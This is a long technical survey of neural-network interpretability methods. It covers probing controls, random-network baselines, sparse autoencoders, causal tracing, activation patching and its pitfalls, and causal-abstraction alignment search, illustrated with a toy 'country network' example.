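*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. A probe that memorises labels needs more bits under this measure, which does not require careful tuning of the probe.

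Control tasks remain in use. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe memorised items one by one, but a probe could be highly selective on K and still be tracking the capital rather than the country. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore overstates the result when it says that high selectivity indicates that the state genuinely encodes the property.

The control also has to test for the particular shortcut available in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263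 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Random labels are also a useful control only if they follow a rule that holds in both training and testing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe scored 31.85%. An attention probe, which learns how to combine states from many positions, scored 87.98%, but only 28.24% when trained on random labels. The paper concludes that the attention probe extracts information instead of doing extra computation. But if each question had its own random label, no probe could have beaten chance on new questions, however much computation it did. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by assigning each word a random label and keeping it the same in training and testing.

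### Information that the task does not need

A network may not need the information its state contains. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020; conference version 2021) by training networks on data in which a property could not help with the task.

Their networks were trained to classify pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so encoding it could not improve a network's answers. The researchers also trained networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Then they probed both kinds of network for tense, using sentences in which it varied.

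For one design, the probe identified tense with 82.79% accuracy when tense was useless in training and 82.93% when it varied. Guessing would have given 50%. The results were similar for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, probes for tense scored only about 63% with the same design. Even then, accuracy was nearly the same whether or not tense varied in training.

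In a further experiment, the task was to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half the strings had the letter c inserted at random. Its presence had nothing to do with the task, yet a probe could detect it from the network's states well above chance. Networks with smaller states kept less of this information.

These networks were older designs than transformers, so the exact figures may not carry over. The general point does not depend on the design, because training rewards correct outputs and need not remove harmless information. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, since a network can't use information that its state lacks. However, a linear probe may fail even when the information is present, if its format is complicated.

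### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe recovers by removing that information and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) applied this test to BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from their context.

The method begins with an ordinary linear probe. The simplest probe uses a single direction, w, with length 1. The researcher removes whatever the state h contains along it:

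h′ = h − (h · w)w

The original probe now fails, but the state may contain the same information in other directions. So the researcher trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its directions too, and repeats this until no new probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The network then continues from the altered state.

Any large alteration can harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They altered the vectors that go into BERT's final word-prediction step. Accuracy starts at about 94% because the word to be predicted was visible in the input. All figures are percentages.

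| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted, before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.34 | 31.76 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.53 | 86.09 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

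Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's last step seems to depend on it. A probe could also recover where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative than it looks, because removing them meant removing 738 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

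Across six properties, there was no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property. Six is a small sample, but one of the properties, the start of phrases, is enough to show that a successful probe does not guarantee that the network uses the property.

Removal may also take away other properties correlated with the target. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the network back the correct labels and retrained its last step. This restored its accuracy for most properties, but not for grammatical relations.

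As a shortcut, many researchers remove only one direction from the state. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a state stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers y perfectly. The network's behaviour collapses if it also used the first number, and doesn't change if it used the second. The state still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

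Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as counting how many brackets are open. In one transformer, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy on the task by nearly a third, but a new probe recovered the count perfectly. In two pretrained models, repeated removal reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to the original, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some states that had seemed to have no effect in fact accounted for most of the accuracy on the task.

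*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports the opposite for a similar task. Probes could recover how deeply brackets were nested and how far apart they were, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on behaviour. By Jiang's argument, a new probe must fail after the removal before we can conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

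In the country network, repeated removal would show that the network does not use the country information in D to answer, because the answers stay the same even when no new probe can recover the country from D. It would not show whether K stands for the country or the capital, since removing one from K also removes the other. Jiang and Elazar and colleagues also remove only what linear probes can find, so a network could still use information in a more complicated format.

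### Baselines from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks have a similar problem, because they often find plausible explanations in networks whose weights are random.

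The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised networks with the same design as the trained one. The results give a p-value, which is small if random networks rarely match the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The first test used linear probes to predict from BERT's states whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only at the middle layers.

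Random networks can do this well because random layers change the vectors for words without making them all the same. A review containing "terrible" still produces a different state from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn which differences matter.

A third test measured how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from the states of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The score was R², for which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The word vectors that enter the first layer scored about 0.45. After they passed through randomised layers, the score fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly more than chance. Training had therefore added something to what was in the word vectors, but much less than comparing the score with 0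 would suggest.

If a probe does as well on a random network as on the trained one, its success is no evidence that the trained network learned to compute the property. The information may still be in the state, and a monitor could still use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, which are largely available from the word vectors alone.

Trained networks sometimes score clearly higher than networks with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in individual numbers of the states of three language models, then repeated the search with random weights. With random weights, the average score fell from 0.801 to 0.608 for Qwen 3.5-4B, from 0.763 to 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and from 0.844 to 0.679 for Mistral 7B.

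The same question arises for *sparse autoencoders*, which search for concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state x as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and most of the z's are zero for any one state. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature and look at the texts in which its z is large. Because there may be tens of thousands of features, they often have a language model describe each one, then score how well a model can predict from the description where the feature is active.

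In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions with random weights. In many settings, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores were near chance when each occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so the method needs some consistent structure in the input.

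The features differed between the random and trained models. In the random models, a typical feature was active only on one word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes it easy to describe but requires no learned concept. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these also had good descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not show that sparse autoencoders have found anything learned, not that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

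Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In some versions, the directions were random and stayed fixed during training. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when the researchers used single features as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when they used features to edit the model's behaviour.

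They also built artificial states from 3,200 known features to see how many the autoencoders would recover. In the more realistic version of the test, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the states. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. A good reconstruction and a convincing description are therefore weak evidence that a feature from a sparse autoencoder is the network's concept of France.

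### The checks a probe should pass

A probe should also beat a classifier that never sees the network. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for unsafe prompts with classifiers that received only the prompt's length or its counts of words, word pairs or short letter sequences. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

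A probe on a network's states can score lower than a classifier given only the input words. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for spatial relations. A linear classifier given only the words of the text, without their order, scored 0.359 on the paper's measure. Neither a linear nor an MLP probe reached this score on any layer of CLIP.

In the country network, each prompt contains the country's name, so a classifier that sees only the prompt would score 100%. No probe of a network state can score higher, and the perfect score on A shows only that A preserves the name or something equivalent to it. A harder test would describe each country without naming it.

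| Check | What failure looks like | What the failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole groups of related inputs | Accuracy falls on new groups | The probe learned to recognise particular inputs |
| Compare with a constant guess and a text-only classifier | They score as well as the probe | The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network did anything with the input |
| Train the same probe on a control task | It scores almost as well on arbitrary labels | The probe can memorise, perhaps with the state's help |
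| Repeat the analysis on random networks | They score as well as the trained one | Learning isn't needed to explain the result |
| Test on inputs that separate related concepts | Accuracy collapses when, say, country and capital come apart | The probe followed the other concept |
| Remove the information, then train a new probe | The new probe still succeeds | The removal was incomplete and shows nothing about use |
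| Run the network after a complete removal | Behaviour stays the same, or random removal does as much harm | There is no evidence that later parts use the information |

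## Causal tracing and patching: does the state make a difference?

A probe does equally well on A and on its unused copy D, but patching distinguishes them. *Causal tracing* is a form of patching that first corrupts the input so that the network no longer produces the answer, then restores single states to see which of them recover it. It checks the second condition of the dependence test, that changing the state changes the output, and measures the size of the change.

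### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find out where a language model recalls facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The method runs the network three times:

1. In the *clean run*, the network processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records every state.
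2. In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds random numbers, or noise, to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The network usually loses the answer.
3. In the *restored run*, the same noise is present, but the researcher gives one state, at one layer and one position, its value from the clean run. The later layers then continue as usual.

Let P be the probability of the right answer in each run. Two differences matter:

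total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a state raises it again. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.401, its indirect effect would be 0.400, or 43% of the total.

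### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last position of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the network computes its output from the final vector there.

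At the last position of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference between layers. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector for the subject and add facts about the subject.

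They supported this with an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the vector for the Space Needle leads to, say, "Paris". In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

The tracing results are good evidence that the state at layer 15 affects the network's output, but much weaker evidence about what that state represents. The noise destroys all the information about the Space Needle available to the network, so the restored vector might stand for the tower, its location or landmarks in general.

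### Tracing does not predict where edits work

If tracing shows where a network stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time to measure the tracing effect at different layers, and used ROME to edit the fact at the same layers.

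The tracing effect barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where tracing found a stronger effect. At most layers the correlation was near zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so its edits may have succeeded too often for anything to predict them. However, Hase and colleagues found a similarly weak link between tracing and edit success with other editing methods and other ways of measuring success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. When they tried different tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, tracing still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

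They conclude that tracing finds where the network carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing finds where a change can override that information. In the country network, an engineer could add a rule to the last stage that outputs "Rome" whenever a question is about a capital and S is 6. The edit would work for France, although S previously had no influence on the word. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the network stored the fact in the place the engineer edited.

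### Noise or another prompt

A researcher can also corrupt a prompt by swapping its subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts about facts. The effect of restoring MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

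Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise makes the network's inputs so unusual that its normal mechanisms break. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a smaller model, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. One attention head in the first layer helps by detecting that "John" is repeated. With noise, the head largely stopped detecting this, and tracing wrongly suggested that the head made the right answer less likely.

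Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps but do not dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps produced the sharper peak. They also recommend measuring the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the odds between the right answer and a particular wrong one, because the probability of the right answer can miss components that work against that answer.

A swap also lets the researcher choose what to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds states that depend on the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds states that depend on the language.

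But a swap cannot reveal anything that is the same for both prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals states that distinguish the two politicians. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it misses any component that only ensures the answer is a country. G in the country network is one such component.

### Restoring or removing

Causal tracing restores a clean state in a corrupted run to test whether that state is enough to bring the answer back. A researcher can also do the opposite and remove a state, by putting its corrupted value into the clean run, to test whether the network needs it to keep the answer.

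The table shows the results of applying both to the country network. The clean prompt asks for the capital of France, and the other prompt asks for the capital of either music or Italy. We stipulate that A and K are empty when the prompt names no country, and that G depends directly on the prompt and not on A. Each cell gives the word the network outputs.

| State | Remove: music's value in the France run | Restore: France's value in the music run | Remove: Italy's value in the France run | Restore: France's value in the Italy run |
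|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no word | "unknown" | "Rome" | "Paris" |
| D | "Paris" | "unknown" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
| G | "unknown" | no word | "Paris" | "Rome" |
| S | "Paris" | "unknown" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
| K | no word | "unknown" | "Rome" | "Paris" |

With the music prompt, removing A, G or K stops the network from outputting "Paris", but restoring any one of them does not bring the answer back. The network needs both a capital in K and a 1 in G to output "Paris", and each patch supplies only one of these. With the Italy prompt, removing A or K also stops the network from outputting "Paris", and restoring either one brings the answer back. Removing or restoring G has no effect, because G is 1 for both countries.

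Swapping countries excludes G, so it is the right test for finding a representation of the country, but a search for everything the answer requires should include the music prompt. With noise, it can be hard to know which experiment one has done, because the noise might leave the network with something like the name of another country or destroy the name so thoroughly that G falls to 0. In the second case, restoring A would not bring back the answer, so A would seem not to matter.

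Researchers can also remove a state without a second prompt, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of methods for finding the causes of a model's behaviour, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) define the indirect effect broadly enough to cover all these cases. They compare a measure of behaviour when a state has its natural value with the same measure when it has a replacement value. They warn that the choice of replacement strongly affects which components seem influential.

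### One prompt or many

A patching result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to begin with prompts that differ in one small respect, which helps identify what each state tracks. To confirm an explanation, researchers should then vary everything the explanation mentions. For example, to test whether K stands for the country, they should ask the model about languages as well as capitals.

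Averaging over many prompts can hide differences between them. Meng and colleagues found the strongest average effects in the middle layers. When Hase and colleagues traced facts one at a time in GPT-J, for many of them the effects were strongest at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and a related method usually edit.

### Causes that patching misses

Experiments that change one state at a time can miss real causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, shows how with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if we take away only one throw, and neither throw seems to have caused the break.

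In another version of the story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw is then a backup, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Researchers have found similar backups in language models. In the task with John and Mary, certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. If researchers disable one of them, another head that had contributed little makes up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The measured effect of removing the original component is then only about 30% of its normal contribution, so the component looks less important than it is.

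The dependence test can count too few states as well as too many. Suppose we add a second copy of the capital, K2, to the country network, and the last stage uses it only when K is empty. If we empty K, the answer is still "Paris", which makes K seem irrelevant, but replacing its contents with "Rome" shows that K matters. Patching K2 alone never has any effect, so K2 fails the test even though it holds the capital and is available for use. We would discover its role only by emptying K first.

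Mueller suggests combining removal with the opposite intervention, activating a state on prompts where it is normally inactive. Researchers can also remove the causes they have already found and search again, or change several states together, though there are too many combinations to try them all. Backups are a known problem, but Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated two simultaneous and fully redundant causes in a large language model. Usually the causes' contributions add up, and each cause has a measurable effect by itself.

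Testing a causal chain one link at a time is also risky. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, one state in a network may affect a second, and the second may affect the output, even though changing the first leaves the output the same. To show that the first state passes the dependence test, a researcher has to measure its effect on the output directly.

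States without such an effect can still help explain how the network works. Previous work had found a feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that helps it continue numbered lists, but had not found where the feature came from. Mueller looked for the causes of the feature instead of the model's answer, and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

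### States the network never produces

Patching is informative only if the network processes a patched state as it would a natural one. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural and patched states for three common methods. One method adds an average difference between two groups of states, another uses reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and the third replaces only selected directions. All three produced states that differed measurably from the natural ones.

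A patch that replaces only part of a state can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and all its natural values lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then possible. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside that range. Averages can cause the same problem. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose natural values all lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre, a value the pair never naturally takes.

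Grant and colleagues argue that such a difference is harmless if the later layers ignore it. It does harm if it activates a path that the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. It may also change the network's behaviour in situations that the researcher doesn't test. The same patch can be harmless for a claim about what a layer does overall but harmful for a claim about the steps inside it.

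Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural states when training the procedure that selects what to patch. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the intervention. They present it as a first step rather than a full solution.

Patching a whole state from a real prompt avoids part of the problem, since the network does produce that value. But its combination with the network's other states may still be unnatural. When we patch Italy into A in a run about France, the network has A = Italy and S = 6, which no prompt would produce.

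### The dispute over the subspace illusion

Concepts often seem to correspond to directions in a vector rather than to whole vectors, so researchers also patch single directions. Let h be the state in the current run, h′ the state in the other run, and v a direction of length 1. The patch changes h only along v:

patched state = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even when the network doesn't normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three numbers:

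h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output ignores h₁. The second number, h₂, could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Now take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

- The states are h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5).
- The patch adds (2, 2, 0), so the patched state is (3, 2, 1).
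- The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output changes from 1 to 5, as if we had patched h₃. The direction varies with the input because of h₁ and affects the output because of h₂, but neither h₁ nor h₂ does both. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *disconnected* and h₂ *dormant*. In the country network, D could serve as h₁, since it holds the country and nothing uses it. If the network also had a dormant state that could override the answer, a patch along a combination of D and that state could make D look like the network's representation of the country.

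They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched between these groups of heads for directions that would make the model act as if the two names had changed places. They looked inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

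| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole state made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Such MLPs have many disconnected directions. This one reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

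Makelov and colleagues also offer an explanation for Hase and colleagues' result. They approximated ROME edits with interventions along one direction, then removed the disconnected part of that direction. The success score fell below 0.001, out of a maximum of 1, in every case. This suggests that ROME can work by opening a normally inactive path through an MLP, whether or not the MLP stored the fact.

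Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to h₃, the right answer in the three-number network. The direction (0, 0, 1) also has a part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that doesn't affect the output because it changes 2h₂ and h₃ by opposite amounts. Without this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would reject h₃ too. In their view, it is normal for a network's states to vary in ways that don't affect later layers.

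They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 small. The patch in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They often see much higher success rates in their own studies with similar methods, such as 85%, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself, because several components contribute to the same signal.

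Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part is not enough to identify an illusion. But their argument doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP state fails to reproduce the effect of patching one direction in it. The MLP might contain two parts that both track the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that exchange information. Even if the MLP does contain two such parts, as a whole it does not normally pass the signal on. Anyone who claims that a network uses a particular direction should therefore patch the whole state as well.

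### What a successful patch supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. They distinguish three kinds of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents it there. If changing the layer makes the model refuse more often, they can say that the change affects refusals under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model. The third kind of evidence concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it, and the answer may not hold for other prompts.

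Joshi and colleagues also ask which explanations an experiment can distinguish. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show that a feature stands for one rather than the other. The same is true of country and capital in K when every prompt asks for a present-day capital.

They consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. Mueller had written two years earlier that such cases are easy to study in neural networks, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with any state changed. This is true once researchers have specified the state and the replacement value. It is much harder to find out what a model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, because researchers must first establish which change to its states amounts to recognising harm.

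This difficulty leads to a more general objection that no procedure can validate an intervention unless a person judges what the intervention means. Causal methods need well-defined variables but cannot supply them. "More sleep", for example, is not well defined until we say how students get it, since a later start to the school day may affect exam results differently from a sleeping pill. Likewise, someone who says that an attention head makes a model truthful has to decide what counts as truthful and which change to the head makes the model more so, however precise the patch is. If the objection is right, researchers should publish how they labelled their examples as carefully as they publish their code, and other people should check samples of the labels.

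The objection is right about labels, but it doesn't affect the measurements. Patching A changes "Paris" to "Rome" whatever anyone thinks A means. The claim that A stands for the country is an interpretation that a person has to propose. Others can then test it with questions about languages, where patching A changes the answer and patching K does not.

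## Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching A shows that the network's answer changes. A stricter test also checks whether it changes to the right answer, as determined by an algorithm written down in advance. This test comes from a framework called *causal abstraction*, in which an algorithm counts as a simplified description of a network if changing corresponding parts of the two has the same effect.

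### Swapping values in both

The following algorithm answers the country network's questions with two named variables:

1. Set *country* to the country that the prompt names.
2. Set *capital* to the capital of *country*.
3. If the question is about a capital, answer with *capital*. If it is about a language, answer with the language of *country*.

An *alignment map* pairs each variable with part of the network. The obvious map here pairs *country* with A and *capital* with K. An *interchange intervention* uses two prompts, a base and a donor. The researcher runs both the algorithm and the network on the base, but sets one variable and its paired network state to the values they have on the donor. The swap succeeds if the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

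Suppose the base is "What is the capital of France?", the donor is "What is the language of Japan?", and we swap *country*. In the algorithm, *country* becomes Japan, *capital* becomes Tokyo, and the answer is "Tokyo". In the network, A becomes Japan, K becomes Tokyo, and the output is also "Tokyo", so the swap succeeds.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that succeed:

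accuracy = swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps

The table shows the accuracy for each state when we pair it with *country*. We compute accuracy over all pairs of the eight prompts that name a country, and score only the output word.

| State paired with *country* | All pairs of prompts | Pairs that name different countries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| D | 25% | 0% |
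| G | 25% | 0% |
| S | 25% | 0% |
| K | 62.5% | 50% |

D, G and S score 25% because a quarter of the pairs contain the same country twice, and for those pairs the correct result is no change. This is the baseline for a state that the network doesn't use.

Pairing K with *country* fails because patching K doesn't affect questions about languages. Pairing it with *capital* scores 100%, since changing *capital* in the algorithm doesn't affect those questions either. As long as the prompts include questions about languages, this test can settle whether K stands for the country or the capital, which the dependence test could not. If we add prompts such as "What is the capital of music?", the algorithm needs another variable for whether the prompt names a country, and that variable pairs with G.

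### Learning the map as a rotation

The country network keeps each variable in its own state, which trained networks rarely do. Suppose two numbers together store two facts, u and v, each of which is 1 or −1:

h = ((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2)

A base with u = 1 and v = 1 has the state (0, 1.41), and a donor with u = −1 and v = −1 has the state (0, −1.41). Replacing the base's first number with the donor's changes neither u nor v, and replacing the second changes both. To change only u, we rotate both states by 45 degrees to recover (u, v), replace the base's first coordinate with the donor's, and undo the rotation. This gives (−1.41, 0), the correct state for u = −1 and v = 1.

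*Distributed alignment search* learns a rotation of this kind for vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers:

1. Run the network on the base and the donor, and record the two states.
2. Multiply both states by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated state with the donor's.
4. Undo the rotation, and let the network continue from the result.
5. Adjust R to make the algorithm's answer more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

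The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the researcher measures accuracy on swaps that were not used to train the map. Grant and colleagues note that patching single neurons is often the special case in which the map leaves the state unchanged.

Some researchers take high accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models choose pronouns.

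### Content from the algorithm

If a network matches an algorithm, the algorithm's variables could supply the meanings of the network's states. State A would mean the country and state K the capital because those are the variables they pair with. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this view with a task from psychology. A child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. If the shapes differ, the answer is yes when the faces also differ and no when they are identical.

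One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ = whether the shapes are the same
- B₂ = whether the faces are the same
- answer = whether B₁ equals B₂

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and the output already have meanings. B₂'s causal role between the inputs and the output then gives it the meaning that the faces have the same expression. They suggest that whatever corresponds to B₂ in a brain or a neural network inherits this meaning.

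They also give a hand-built network in which two units receive the numbers x₁ and x₂ and compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units are 0 if the numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so together the units correspond to a "same or different" variable. Earlier work on this task found no set of neurons in a trained network that matched the algorithm, but it did find a match after rotating a layer.

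Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for representing a property: a state must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. Matching an algorithm helps with the first two, but misrepresentation is harder to explain. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different faces as the same and gives the wrong answer. It seems to misrepresent the faces. But we could write that exception into the algorithm, and the new algorithm would match the network perfectly and count the state as correct.

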